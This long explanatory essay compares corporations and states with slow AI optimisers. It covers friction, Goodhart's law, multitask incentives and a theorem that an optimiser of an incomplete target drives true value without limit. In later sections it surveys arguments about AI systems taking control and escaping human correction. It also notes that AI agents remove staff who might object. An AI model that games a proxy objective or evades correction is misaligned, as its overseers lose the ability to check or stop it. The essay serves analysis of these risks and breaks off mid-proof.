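# Corporations and states as slow optimisers, and what happens when automation makes them fast

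## The comparison of institutions with slow machines

Companies and government agencies act in their own name. A company can own land, sign contracts and sue, and it may outlive its founders. A tax office keeps collecting a tax long after the politicians who voted for it have left. Writers have compared such institutions with machines since at least the seventeenth century, and in the past decade several have compared them with artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. On this view, a corporation is already a kind of slow AI that runs on people, files and rules instead of circuits.

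One argument about automation starts from that slowness. It has four steps:

1. Institutions promote objectives: their actions, taken together, push some quantity up or down.
2. These objectives match what people want only in part.
3. Friction (the time, cost or consent that each action requires) limits how far and how fast an institution pursues its objective, and so limits the damage from the mismatch.
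4. Automation lowers friction without necessarily speeding up the correction of mistakes.

If all four claims hold, an institution that automates can do more damage before anyone stops it, even if nobody inside it has become greedier or more careless. Each claim could be wrong independently of the others. The fourth seems the weakest, because a computer that speeds up an office's demands can also speed up its refunds.

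An *optimiser* here is a system whose actions tend to push some quantity up or down, whether or not anyone in it intends this. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the term about as broadly in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He described evolution as optimising for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money, and politics for electability. An institution's *objective* is the quantity its behaviour in fact promotes, which may differ from its stated purpose. Both definitions describe only behaviour and leave open whether a firm or a state has goals in any fuller sense.

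### A benefits office, with clerks and with software

Suppose a ministry tells a benefits office to recover money that the office overpaid to claimants. Economists would call the ministry the *principal*, the party that wants the work done, and the office its *agent*, the party that does the work and may have other interests.

Every quarter the office reports one figure to the ministry, the sum it has recovered. Managers whose figure rises get promoted. Nobody counts the letters sent to people who owed nothing. The office's purpose is to see that each claimant gets the right amount, but its objective is the sum recovered. That sum is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the ministry wants. It usually works well enough, because most people who get a letter do owe the money. But some who owe nothing pay anyway, because the letter frightens them or they threw away their old payslips, and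 their payments raise the figure just as much. The gap between what a system promotes and what the people it affects or serves want is its *misalignment*.

At first the office has twenty clerks, who each check five files a day for overpayments by comparing claims with wage records. The records give the date an employer paid, so a worker who was paid late looks as if he had worked while claiming. One match in ten is false for this reason. The clerks have some *discretion*, which is room to decide how, or whether, to apply a rule or order. They use it to telephone the employer when a file looks odd, and so they catch half of the false matches. A supervisor must then sign each letter, which makes the supervisor a *veto point*, a person or body whose consent a decision needs before it takes effect. Out of a hundred files a day, five end in a wrong demand.

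Then the office buys software that compares the whole register with the same wage records every night and prints 2,000 letters by morning. Nobody telephones or signs anything, and 200 of the letters are wrong.

The total harm depends on how long this goes on. *Correction delay* is the time from the start of a harm to its end, covering detection, decision and enforcement. Here a claimant has to spot the fault and appeal, a tribunal has to rule, and the ministry has to make the office stop. Say that takes 300 working days, with clerks or with software. Then:

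wrong demands = cases per day × share wrong × correction delay in days

This gives 100 × 0.05 × 300 = 1,500 with clerks and 2,000 × 0.10 × 300 = 60,000 with software. The faster pace accounts for a factor of twenty in this fortyfold increase, and the loss of the telephone calls accounts for a factor of two. To keep the total at 1,500, the ministry would have to stop the software after seven and a half days.

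The calculation assumes a fixed delay, but in practice automation might shorten it. Two hundred wrong letters a day produce more complaints than five do, and a newspaper may notice within weeks. A programmer who corrects the wage dates corrects them for every later letter, and if the share of errors fell below a quarter of one per cent, the software would wrong fewer people each day than the clerks did. The office could also cancel all 60,000 demands in a night, whereas clerks would have to reopen their 1,500 files by hand. The clerks' slowness could also hurt people, because if the same office pays arrears to those it has underpaid, they wait in the same queue. The example therefore shows how the argument works, but not that it is right. Evidence for that would have to come from the records of governments that have automated such decisions.

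### Friction and inertia

Friction and inertia both make an institution look slow, and people easily confuse them. Friction slows each action. *Inertia* is an institution's tendency to stay on its course after there is reason to change it.

In the benefits office, the friction was the clerk's hour and a half on each file, the telephone call and the signature. The inertia comes from pressures against changing the scheme. The ministry has already included next year's recoveries in its budget, the managers have defended the scheme in public, the contract with the software supplier runs for five years, and admitting one error would invite thousands of refund claims. These pressures do not add to the time each letter takes. The software removes the hour and a half but leaves the pressures in place, so the office acts twenty times as fast and changes course no sooner than before. It may even change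 later if the people who understood the old files have gone.

Friction also slows the correction of mistakes. A refund needs a file, a check and a signature just as a demand does, and an office that automates its demands but keeps paper forms for refunds could have chosen to automate refunds instead. Inertia can also be useful, because the same reluctance to change will hinder a new minister who wants the office to scrap its appeals procedure.

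People disagreed about the value of friction long before computers. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that every part of an army consists of individuals, the least important of whom "may chance to delay things or somehow make them go ..." (in the translation quoted by The Dupuy Institute). He called this friction, and for a commander it is a nuisance. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, valued friction as a protection. In a 1926 dissent, excerpted in The Nation, he argued that the constitutional convention of 1787 separated the powers of government "not to promote efficiency" but so that the "inevitable friction" among three departments would save the people from autocracy. He was describing the purpose of the friction, which leaves open how well it has worked. The idea that friction limits harm seems to owe more to this constitutional tradition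 than to anything in the AI literature.

### The comparison from Hobbes to DeLong

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as a machine. If a watch moves itself by springs and wheels, he asked, why not say that it has an artificial life? He called the state an "Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than the natural one, which people made for their own protection. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and laws are its reason and will. Man is both its material and its maker. Its business is the people's safety. Hobbes described its failures as sedition, which he called sickness, and civil war, which he called death. The passage doesn't discuss the state drifting toward some other purpose, or the speed at which it acts.

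In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, discussed a proposal by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. Wiener found the machine itself too crude to be frightening. He worried about people who might use such machines to control everyone else, or who might govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He argued that an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine whatever it is made of, and he counted bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations among the "machines of flesh and blood". The danger he saw was that they would follow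 instructions too literally. He thought a corporation could grant wishes much as the talisman does in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. The passage covers the first two steps of the argument, that organisations have objectives and that these are imperfect, but it does not discuss how fast organisations act.

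Wiener made the speed argument ten years later, about machines, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A machine may be open to human criticism in theory, but the criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. His example was a bottle factory with a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. An off switch does not solve this, because people may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information that they ought to. They are like a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Wiener thought trouble likely wherever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. The bottle factory is a firm, so his argument extends easily from machines to institutions. But when he discussed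 science, a human enterprise, he reversed the speeds. There the individual scientist is fast, and the larger process is so slow that the scientist can see only a small part of it.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) applied the comparison to modern AI. He took up Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that such a machine lacks insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and that corporations already lack it. He granted that a company's leaders may have insight, but said that capitalism does not reward them for using it. He thought regulation should provide the check from outside, but that the internet had almost no regulation. Chiang cited Facebook's old motto about moving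 fast and breaking things as a sign of indifference to other people's losses, but his argument does not depend on how fast companies move.

Chiang also concluded that fears of superintelligent AI, though probably sincere, reflect the habits of the businessmen who hold them and need not reflect a real threat. In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, and nobody treats that as evidence on whether black holes exist. He accepted that corporations resemble the feared AI. The people at Facebook, for example, know that users enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander seems right that this likeness cannot show that AI is safe. By the same reasoning, it cannot show that corporations are dangerous, and claims about institutions need evidence from institutions themselves.

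In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig in December 2017, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He dated their invention to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, when a British act let anyone register a company for a fee. Companies have different overt goals, such as making cars or beer, but Stross held that they share the implicit goal of earning revenue, because a company that earns none goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one. A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings instead, by lobbying for favourable laws or by bribery.

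Regulators are the usual check on all this, and Stross described two ways they fail. People from an industry can end up running its regulator, which is known as capture, and regulation can lag behind technology. The EU's rule on cookie notices would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, and Uber was eight years old when a European court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross added that the law would do even worse against true AIs, because they change too fast for it to follow.

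This point about slow correction is hard to reconcile with the claim that slowness has kept institutions tolerable. Uber and the web advertisers were software businesses and could be counted as early cases of automation, but his longest example was the car industry with its suppliers and road builders, to which he attributed about one and a quarter million deaths a year. Friction did not prevent that harm. Regulation made cars safer, as he also said, but this took decades, and cars still came without standard seat belts in the 1950s and without crumple zones in the 1970s.

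The weblog Boing Boing endorsed the comparison but disputed part of Stross's history. Stross blamed much of what went wrong with the web on the decision, around 1995, to pay for it with advertising. Boing Boing replied that if readers had paid a small sum for each page instead, the same companies would have maximised those payments by the same means, because their objective would not have changed.

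In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (September 2025), the economist Brad DeLong extended the comparison to markets, bureaucracies, democracies, corporations, ideologies and professions. He called them "slow-AI" systems because they use rules and norms to process information and coordinate large numbers of people. A market, for instance, turns scattered knowledge about wants and scarcities into prices. DeLong views these systems more favourably than Chiang or Stross does. He wrote that modern societies would collapse into poverty without them, though he acknowledged that they can terrify the people caught up in them. He saw large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, as the latest example, but "no longer slow, but fast", adaptive and potentially autonomous. He prefaced that description with "I guess" and offered no measurement of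 the difference in speed.

DeLong's wider class affects the fourth step. People correct firms and ministries partly through elections, regulators and professional bodies. If DeLong is right, these are also slow machines with imperfect objectives, and automation might make them faster too.

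## How firms and states come to act as if they had goals

Nobody in the benefits office had chosen the sum recovered as its objective. Institutions can acquire an objective in at least three ways. Founders and legislators write goals into charters and statutes. Managers pass goals down a hierarchy through budgets, pay and promotion. Competition removes institutions that do badly on some measure, whatever their members intended. Most institutions have been shaped in all three ways, and the resulting objectives sometimes conflict.

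### Charters, directors' duties and statutes

A written goal can outlast the people who wrote it. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* describes how constitutions and decision procedures preserve an organised group's identity while its members come and go. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) gave examples of groups that work under set instructions: corporations have to comply with policies their shareholders endorsed, public bodies have specific briefs, and governments are more or less bound to a party programme.

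Company law adds duties for directors. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to spend the money on a larger factory and cheaper cars, and two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 1919 that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But the court let the new factory go ahead, because judges are not business experts. American courts still defer to directors, so a director who can give a plausible account of long-run profit may do almost anything lawful. Under the British Companies Act of 2006, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and have regard to employees, suppliers and the environment. These rules point a company towards its owners' interests but seldom determine a particular decision.

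Public bodies often have vaguer instructions. Since 1977 the US Congress has required the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The statute doesn't specify how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation, so the bank's officials have to decide.

### Budgets, bonuses and promotion

Few employees read their company's charter, but most know what their manager will reward. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For an organisation, this requires each unit's goals to fit those of the units above it, which the paper calls vertical alignment, and those of neighbouring units, which it calls horizontal alignment. An organisation can have some vertical alignment but little horizontal alignment.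 For example, if a company pays its sales staff for orders and its credit staff for avoiding bad debts, both groups serve profit up to a point, but they will disagree about customers who might not pay.

Even a chief executive's rewards can be only weakly linked to the company's goal. The economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990) that an American chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for each $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman found in 1998 that grants of shares and options had since made the link much stronger. So how hard a company pursues profit depends partly on pay contracts, which a board can change within a year.

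Government departments have no profits to share. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Department of Defense, proposed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that they maximise their budgets instead. He thought that the salary, reputation, power and patronage of a bureau's head all rise with its budget. Because the bureau is usually the only supplier of its service and knows its costs better than the legislature does, it can offer the legislature a whole package to accept or reject.

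Suppose a legislature values the first food inspection of the year at $100 and each further one at ten cents less, while every inspection costs $60. The legislature would do best with 400 inspections, which cost $24,000 and are worth about $32,000 to it. Beyond that, each one costs more than it is worth. But 800 inspections are worth about $48,000 in total and also cost $48,000, so a legislature that has to choose between 800 and none has no reason to refuse. The bureau offers 800, of which the last is worth $20. In general terms:

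value of Q units = aQ − bQ², and cost of Q units = cQ

best quantity for the legislature = (a − c) / 2b

quantity the bureau supplies = (a − c) / b

The bureau supplies twice the best number of inspections, unless inspections are very cheap. In that case it stops sooner, at the point where one more would be worth nothing to the legislature and bring in no more money. Nobody in this model is lazy or corrupt, and the inspectors may sincerely believe in inspections.

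The model assumes a passive legislature, but real legislatures hold hearings, commission audits and compare costs. Its account of officials is also doubtful. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little from money that passes straight through to contractors or claimants. He thought they would rather have a small office with interesting work near the minister, and that this helped to explain why British departments had handed routine work to separate agencies. Niskanen himself came to think that bureaus maximise only their discretionary budget, which is what is left after paying the minimum cost of the service.

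### Survival of the profitable and the well funded

An institution can also end up with an objective that nobody gave it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer further along would meet only the travellers who took that road, and might conclude that they had planned well. In the same way, profitable firms survive and others copy them, so profitable habits become common even if no manager understands why they work.

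Competition closes many firms. Roughly half of new American business establishments are gone within five years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Yet the survivors differ widely. In a 2011 review of productivity research, Chad Syverson reported that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. If selection were severe, the weaker plants would have closed. A contributor to *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, a forum discussion about the power of organisations, argued that law, culture, owners and natural selection all push companies towards profit, so either companies pursue it and aren't very good at it, or they don't really have even that goal. The reply was that some companies fail and others are very good at it. That seems fair, but it means that "corporations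 maximise profit" describes some companies much better than others.

Selection seems weaker among government bodies than among firms. Governments that lose support lose office, but the agencies under them usually carry on. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman counted 175 US federal agencies in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. David Lewis later disputed the impression this left that agencies rarely end, finding that about 62 per cent of those created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. An agency can also end because a new president dislikes its purpose, however well it performs.

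War often decided which states survived. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly compared European rulers with racketeers, because they charged people for protection from dangers they had partly created. A king who wanted to defeat his rivals needed soldiers, and taxes to pay them. He needed assessors, records and courts to collect the taxes, and he often had to bargain for the consent of the people whose money and service he depended on. Much of this administration remained after the war and made the next one easier to pay for. Tilly did not think that these kings had set out to build national states. Those who raised less revenue tended to lose their territory to those who raised more. In an earlier book, he counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900.

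On this account, a state's objective is closer to revenue and military strength than to the people's safety, which Hobbes considered its business. But the account was based on European history. Jeffrey Herbst argued in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that African rulers, who had plenty of land and few people to govern, faced much less pressure of this kind. Conquest has also eliminated very few states anywhere since 1945, so the threat of it is probably not what keeps modern states collecting revenue.

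### A conclusion that most members reject

List and Pettit showed that an institution's objective can be more than the wishes of its members added together, using an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
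|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court votes on the conclusion, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If the court votes on the two premises and then applies the law, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. If the court votes on both the premises and the conclusion, its answers contradict each other.

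The gap can be wider. List and Pettit also imagined three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But if the company votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company makes a sacrifice that none of its owners wants.

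They then proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, gives every member equal weight, and treats every question in the same way. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its members.

A group's earlier decisions also seem to be a source of inertia, because they can hold it to a course that most of its members would not choose afresh. List and Pettit described a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose its three members all want a balanced budget, but only one of them supported both earlier decisions. The other two oppose cutting other spending, but the party has to do it or go back on something it has announced.

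Philosophers disagree about whether such a group is an agent. *Groups as fictional agents* starts from the principle that we should credit a system with no more intelligence than we need to understand its behaviour. We can explain the court's decision with just three judges and a voting rule, which favours the view that the court's "mind" is a useful fiction. The argument about automation does not depend on settling this, because the defendant pays the same damages whether or not the court is an agent.

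### The case against a single goal

Many groups may be inconsistent if consistency requires special rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result about this in 1951. An older example is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three ministers rank three uses for some money. The first ranks them hospitals, roads, tax cuts; the second roads, tax cuts, hospitals; and the third tax cuts, hospitals, roads. By two votes to one, the cabinet prefers hospitals to roads, roads to tax cuts, and tax cuts to hospitals. It therefore has no favourite, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

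Arrow asked whether a better voting method could always produce a consistent group ranking. He wanted the method to accept any set of individual rankings, follow the members when they all agree, compare two options only by how the members rank those two, and give no single member the power to decide everything. With three or more options, no method can meet all these requirements. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004), a companion paper with the same main title as List and Pettit's, explains that Arrow's theorem does not carry over directly to connected judgments such as those of the court, so List and Pettit needed a separate theorem.

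Arrow's theorem shows that consistency cannot be guaranteed, but it does not show that groups are usually inconsistent. If all the ministers placed the options on one line from left to right and preferred those nearest their own position, majority voting would give a clear winner. An organisation can also avoid inconsistency by letting one person make the final decision. Many firms do roughly this, which is one reason to expect a firm to act more like a single agent than a parliament does.

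The political scientist Graham Allison made a different objection in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. In the rational actor model, each government is one mind that weighs costs and benefits, and the Americans chose a naval blockade because it was firmer than a protest and safer than an air strike. In the organisational process model, governments mostly carry out routines. Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba to the standard layout they used at home and did not camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs. A single mind that wanted secrecy would have been unlikely to leave them so easy to identify. In the governmental politics model, decisions result from bargaining, and the blockade emerged from days of argument among advisers, some of whom had at first favoured an air strike.

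Stephen Krasner replied in 1972 that the bargaining model understates the power of the president, who picks the bargainers and can overrule them. He also worried that the model excuses leaders from responsibility. Routines are harder to dismiss, and they can push steadily in one direction. The benefits office raised the sum it recovered just by following a routine.

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described "organised anarchies", such as universities, where members have unclear aims, don't fully understand how their work produces results, and drift in and out of meetings. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arrive separately, and what gets decided depends largely on which of them happen to coincide. Someone may have a solution before they have a problem, as when they have bought a computer and want a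 use for it. In their computer simulation, decisions that solved a problem were less common than decisions made before anyone had raised the problem or after it had moved to another meeting. They thought the model described any organisation some of the time, and universities much of the time.

Institutions therefore fit the description of an optimiser to very different degrees. The AI researcher Katja Grace offers a scale for this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. A thermostat is near one end of her scale, and a system that upgrades the house, funds research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees would be near the other.

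A debt collector with one owner, one figure to report and a real risk of closure acts much as if it had a goal, and so does a sales force on commission or a tax office with a revenue target. Diversified companies and family firms fit this description less well. Universities, coalition governments and legislatures fit it badly, and whole states fit it worst, except perhaps in wartime. But parts of a badly fitting institution can fit well. A ministry with no consistent aim may have a recovery unit that pursues a single number every day, and the buyer of automation software is usually a unit like this. Such a number is a proxy, and proxies tend to become less reliable as people try harder to optimise them.

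### How far a corporation resembles a superintelligent AI

Some people take the comparison further and call corporations superintelligent, meaning that they outperform people at nearly all mental work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts this only in a limited sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three kinds of superintelligence: speed, collective (many minds working together), and quality of thought. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved even that term for something far more powerful than any existing group.

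Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that a company can far outperform any individual when the work can be divided among many people. This is why Boeing can design a better airliner than any one engineer. Some work can't be divided this way. If Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player, but it would not have played much better than that person. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd of people on the internet. Yudkowsky thought that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. Companies also can't redesign their employees' brains or make anyone think faster by hiring more people.

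He found their goals equally unlike those of the AI he feared, a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Executives may pass up profit because they fear prosecution or have other things in their lives. For example, executives who had a rival's chief executive murdered would bear the legal risk themselves, while the company would get most of the benefit. A company also operates among governments, competitors and customers made up of people as clever and fast as its own.

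Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, turned part of this into a small model. The quality of each person's idea is drawn from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the company keeps the best idea. The expected best of ten ideas is about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before, and a real company does worse than the model because colleagues think alike and managers have to recognise the best idea. Miles also separated throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to one thing. A large company has high throughput, but it can't respond faster than the people in it and is usually much slower. He thought this slowness was a big part of why governments can control companies at all.

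*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* takes an opposing view. The essay treats organisations, including their computers, as already intelligent, because economists routinely model them as having preferences and because they are effective at getting results. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then led an AI safety research institute, that organisations are less versatile than humans.

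Grace used the comparison to challenge the usual argument for AI danger, which is that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that the systems could take control of the future. Grace replaced "AI" with "corporation" and found that most of the argument still made sense. Corporations have goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they gather power. Yet most people think the problems they cause are serious but manageable. If corporations are manageable because they consist of humans, or because they are not clever or coherent enough, the argument about AI needs to include those conditions and show that AI is different.

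Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each contains only a small part of humanity and its members are hard to coordinate. They argued that AI systems could keep growing more capable without these limits. They added that economic competition might also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but far more slowly than AI is advancing. A reader of Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, pointed out that the people inside a corporation can usually stop it from going too far, and that large conspiracies tend to leak.

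Another reply on the same forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objected to the choice of example. The most powerful human organisations are governments, which have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them several times. Companies might have done the same if governments had let them. The reply concluded that the record of governments may support or undermine the argument that AI is dangerous. This seems right, and the record also weakens any general claim that large institutions stay manageable because people run them.

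Grace's objection does show that the argument about AI needs extra premises. Most of the premises in the replies describe organisations made up of people, and Miles said he was assuming, for simplicity, that corporations don't use AI. A company that hands a department's work to AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision) may respond faster than its staff did, and it loses some of the people who might have objected or talked to a newspaper. It would still have competitors, regulators and customers. It is harder to say whether it would also become more single-minded, because if it set one AI agent to win orders and another to avoid bad debts, their goals would conflict just as those of sales and credit departments do.

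## How pursuit of a measured target damages what the target stands for

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials rely on them for control. He had in mind Britain's money supply, whose link to the rest of the economy had looked stable until the authorities tried to use it to guide policy. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong, because some measures remain useful as targets for decades, so it is more helpful to know how a target goes wrong.

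David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). All four could occur in the benefits office.

- *Regressional*: a high score is partly luck. If the ministry promotes the manager who recovered the most last year, it probably gets someone who is good at the job and also had a lucky year, so the next year disappoints.
- *Extremal*: the link between proxy and purpose may hold only within the usual range. An office that recovers five per cent more has probably found more real overpayments. An office that recovers three times as much may have run out of them.
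- *Causal*: well-staffed offices answer letters quickly and also make few mistakes. If the ministry orders every office to answer quickly, it gets quick answers but no extra staff, and so no fewer mistakes.
- *Adversarial*: managers know how the ministry calculates the figure, and they change their behaviour to raise it, for example by demanding money first and checking afterwards.

Regressional error is fairly harmless, since the promoted manager is still likely to be better than average. Extremal and adversarial errors tend to get worse as people pursue the target harder, so they matter more to an argument about automation. An office that prints 2,000 letters a night will run out of real overpayments much sooner than twenty clerks would.

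### Effort moves to the task that pays

A target can do harm even if it measures its own task perfectly, because people have limited time and may take it from other tasks to meet the target. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover. Some teachers even cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

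In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. Suppose the employer can measure one task and not the other. The best bonus for the measured task is then:

best bonus rate = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit that goes into the measured one. R is larger if the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes risk. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth $30 to a school, an extra hour of teaching pupils to argue is worth $50, and each extra hour of practice takes 0.6 of an hour from teaching them to argue. Then B₁ − kB₂ = 30 − 0.6 × 50 = 0, and the school should pay no bonus, however accurate the test is. If test practice made the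 other teaching easier, k would be negative and the bonus should be larger.

In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and any bonus on one task, however small, draws all effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the example of a builder whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care or helpfulness. If the job is worthless without some care, the client should pay a flat fee, even to a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Under the same assumption, the model also helps explain why newspapers may pay freelance writers by the word but give staff reporters a salary.

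Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A third possibility is to make the neglected task easy to check. Edward Lazear found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by about 44 per cent after Safelite, an American windscreen company, began to pay its fitters per windscreen. The company could trace bad fittings to the workers responsible and made them redo the work unpaid, so quality doesn't seem to have suffered.

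### An illustration with eighty hours

In this invented example, an office has 80 staff-hours a week. It spends *a* hours on a measured task, such as sending demands, and *b* hours on an unmeasured one, such as checking them. The true value of its work is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before.

| Measured task (hours) | Unmeasured task (hours) | Measured output | True value | Friction at which the office stops here |
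|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 12.65 | 0.079 |
| 64 | 16 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 0.063 |
| 80 | 0 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 0.056 or less |

Measured output rises all the way down the table. True value rises at first, falls back to where it started, and then drops sharply. Moving the last hour does the most harm, adding 0.06 to measured output and taking 0.94 from true value.

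The last column assumes that the manager gets credit only for measured output. Friction is the effort of moving one more hour, such as retraining someone or persuading a supervisor, expressed in the same units as output. One more hour on the measured task adds about 1/(2√a) to measured output, a gain that shrinks as *a* grows. The manager keeps moving hours until the gain falls below the friction.

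Less friction is sometimes better. When it falls from 0.125 to 0.079, the office moves from a poor division of its time to the best one, but a further fall of about thirty per cent takes it to the worst. Friction determines where the office stops, and that point is the best division only by chance.

Automation could also remove the need to split the 80 hours between the two tasks. If software did all the measured work, the office could spend all 80 hours on checking and do better on both. This arrangement is close to the separate jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended. But a manager who reports only the measured figure has little reason to keep the checkers.

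### A theorem about incomplete targets

In the example the damage is limited, because hours on the unmeasured task can't fall below zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the damage has no limit. They imagined a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person wants more of each of several features of the world, called attributes, but limited resources make it impossible to have unlimited amounts of all of them. The robot's target includes only some of the attributes. The robot pursues this target as far as resources allow, and the target never changes.

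Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, with a value of 20. If the designers put only revenue and engagement in the target, and the other two can fall no lower than zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each targeted attribute and none of the others, for a value of about 14.

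The theorem shows that the robot will eventually push true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad. (Mathematically, for any given value, the set of possible states with at least that value must be compact.) This roughly holds if putting more resources into any one attribute brings diminishing benefits. Second, at least one attribute that the target leaves out must be able to fall far enough.

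The proof starts with any level of value, however low, and the possible state with the highest target score among those at least that good. The robot can score higher still by taking a little from an attribute outside the target and using the resources for one inside it. The new state must be worse than the chosen level, because it scores higher than every possible state at or above that level. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore end up below the level.

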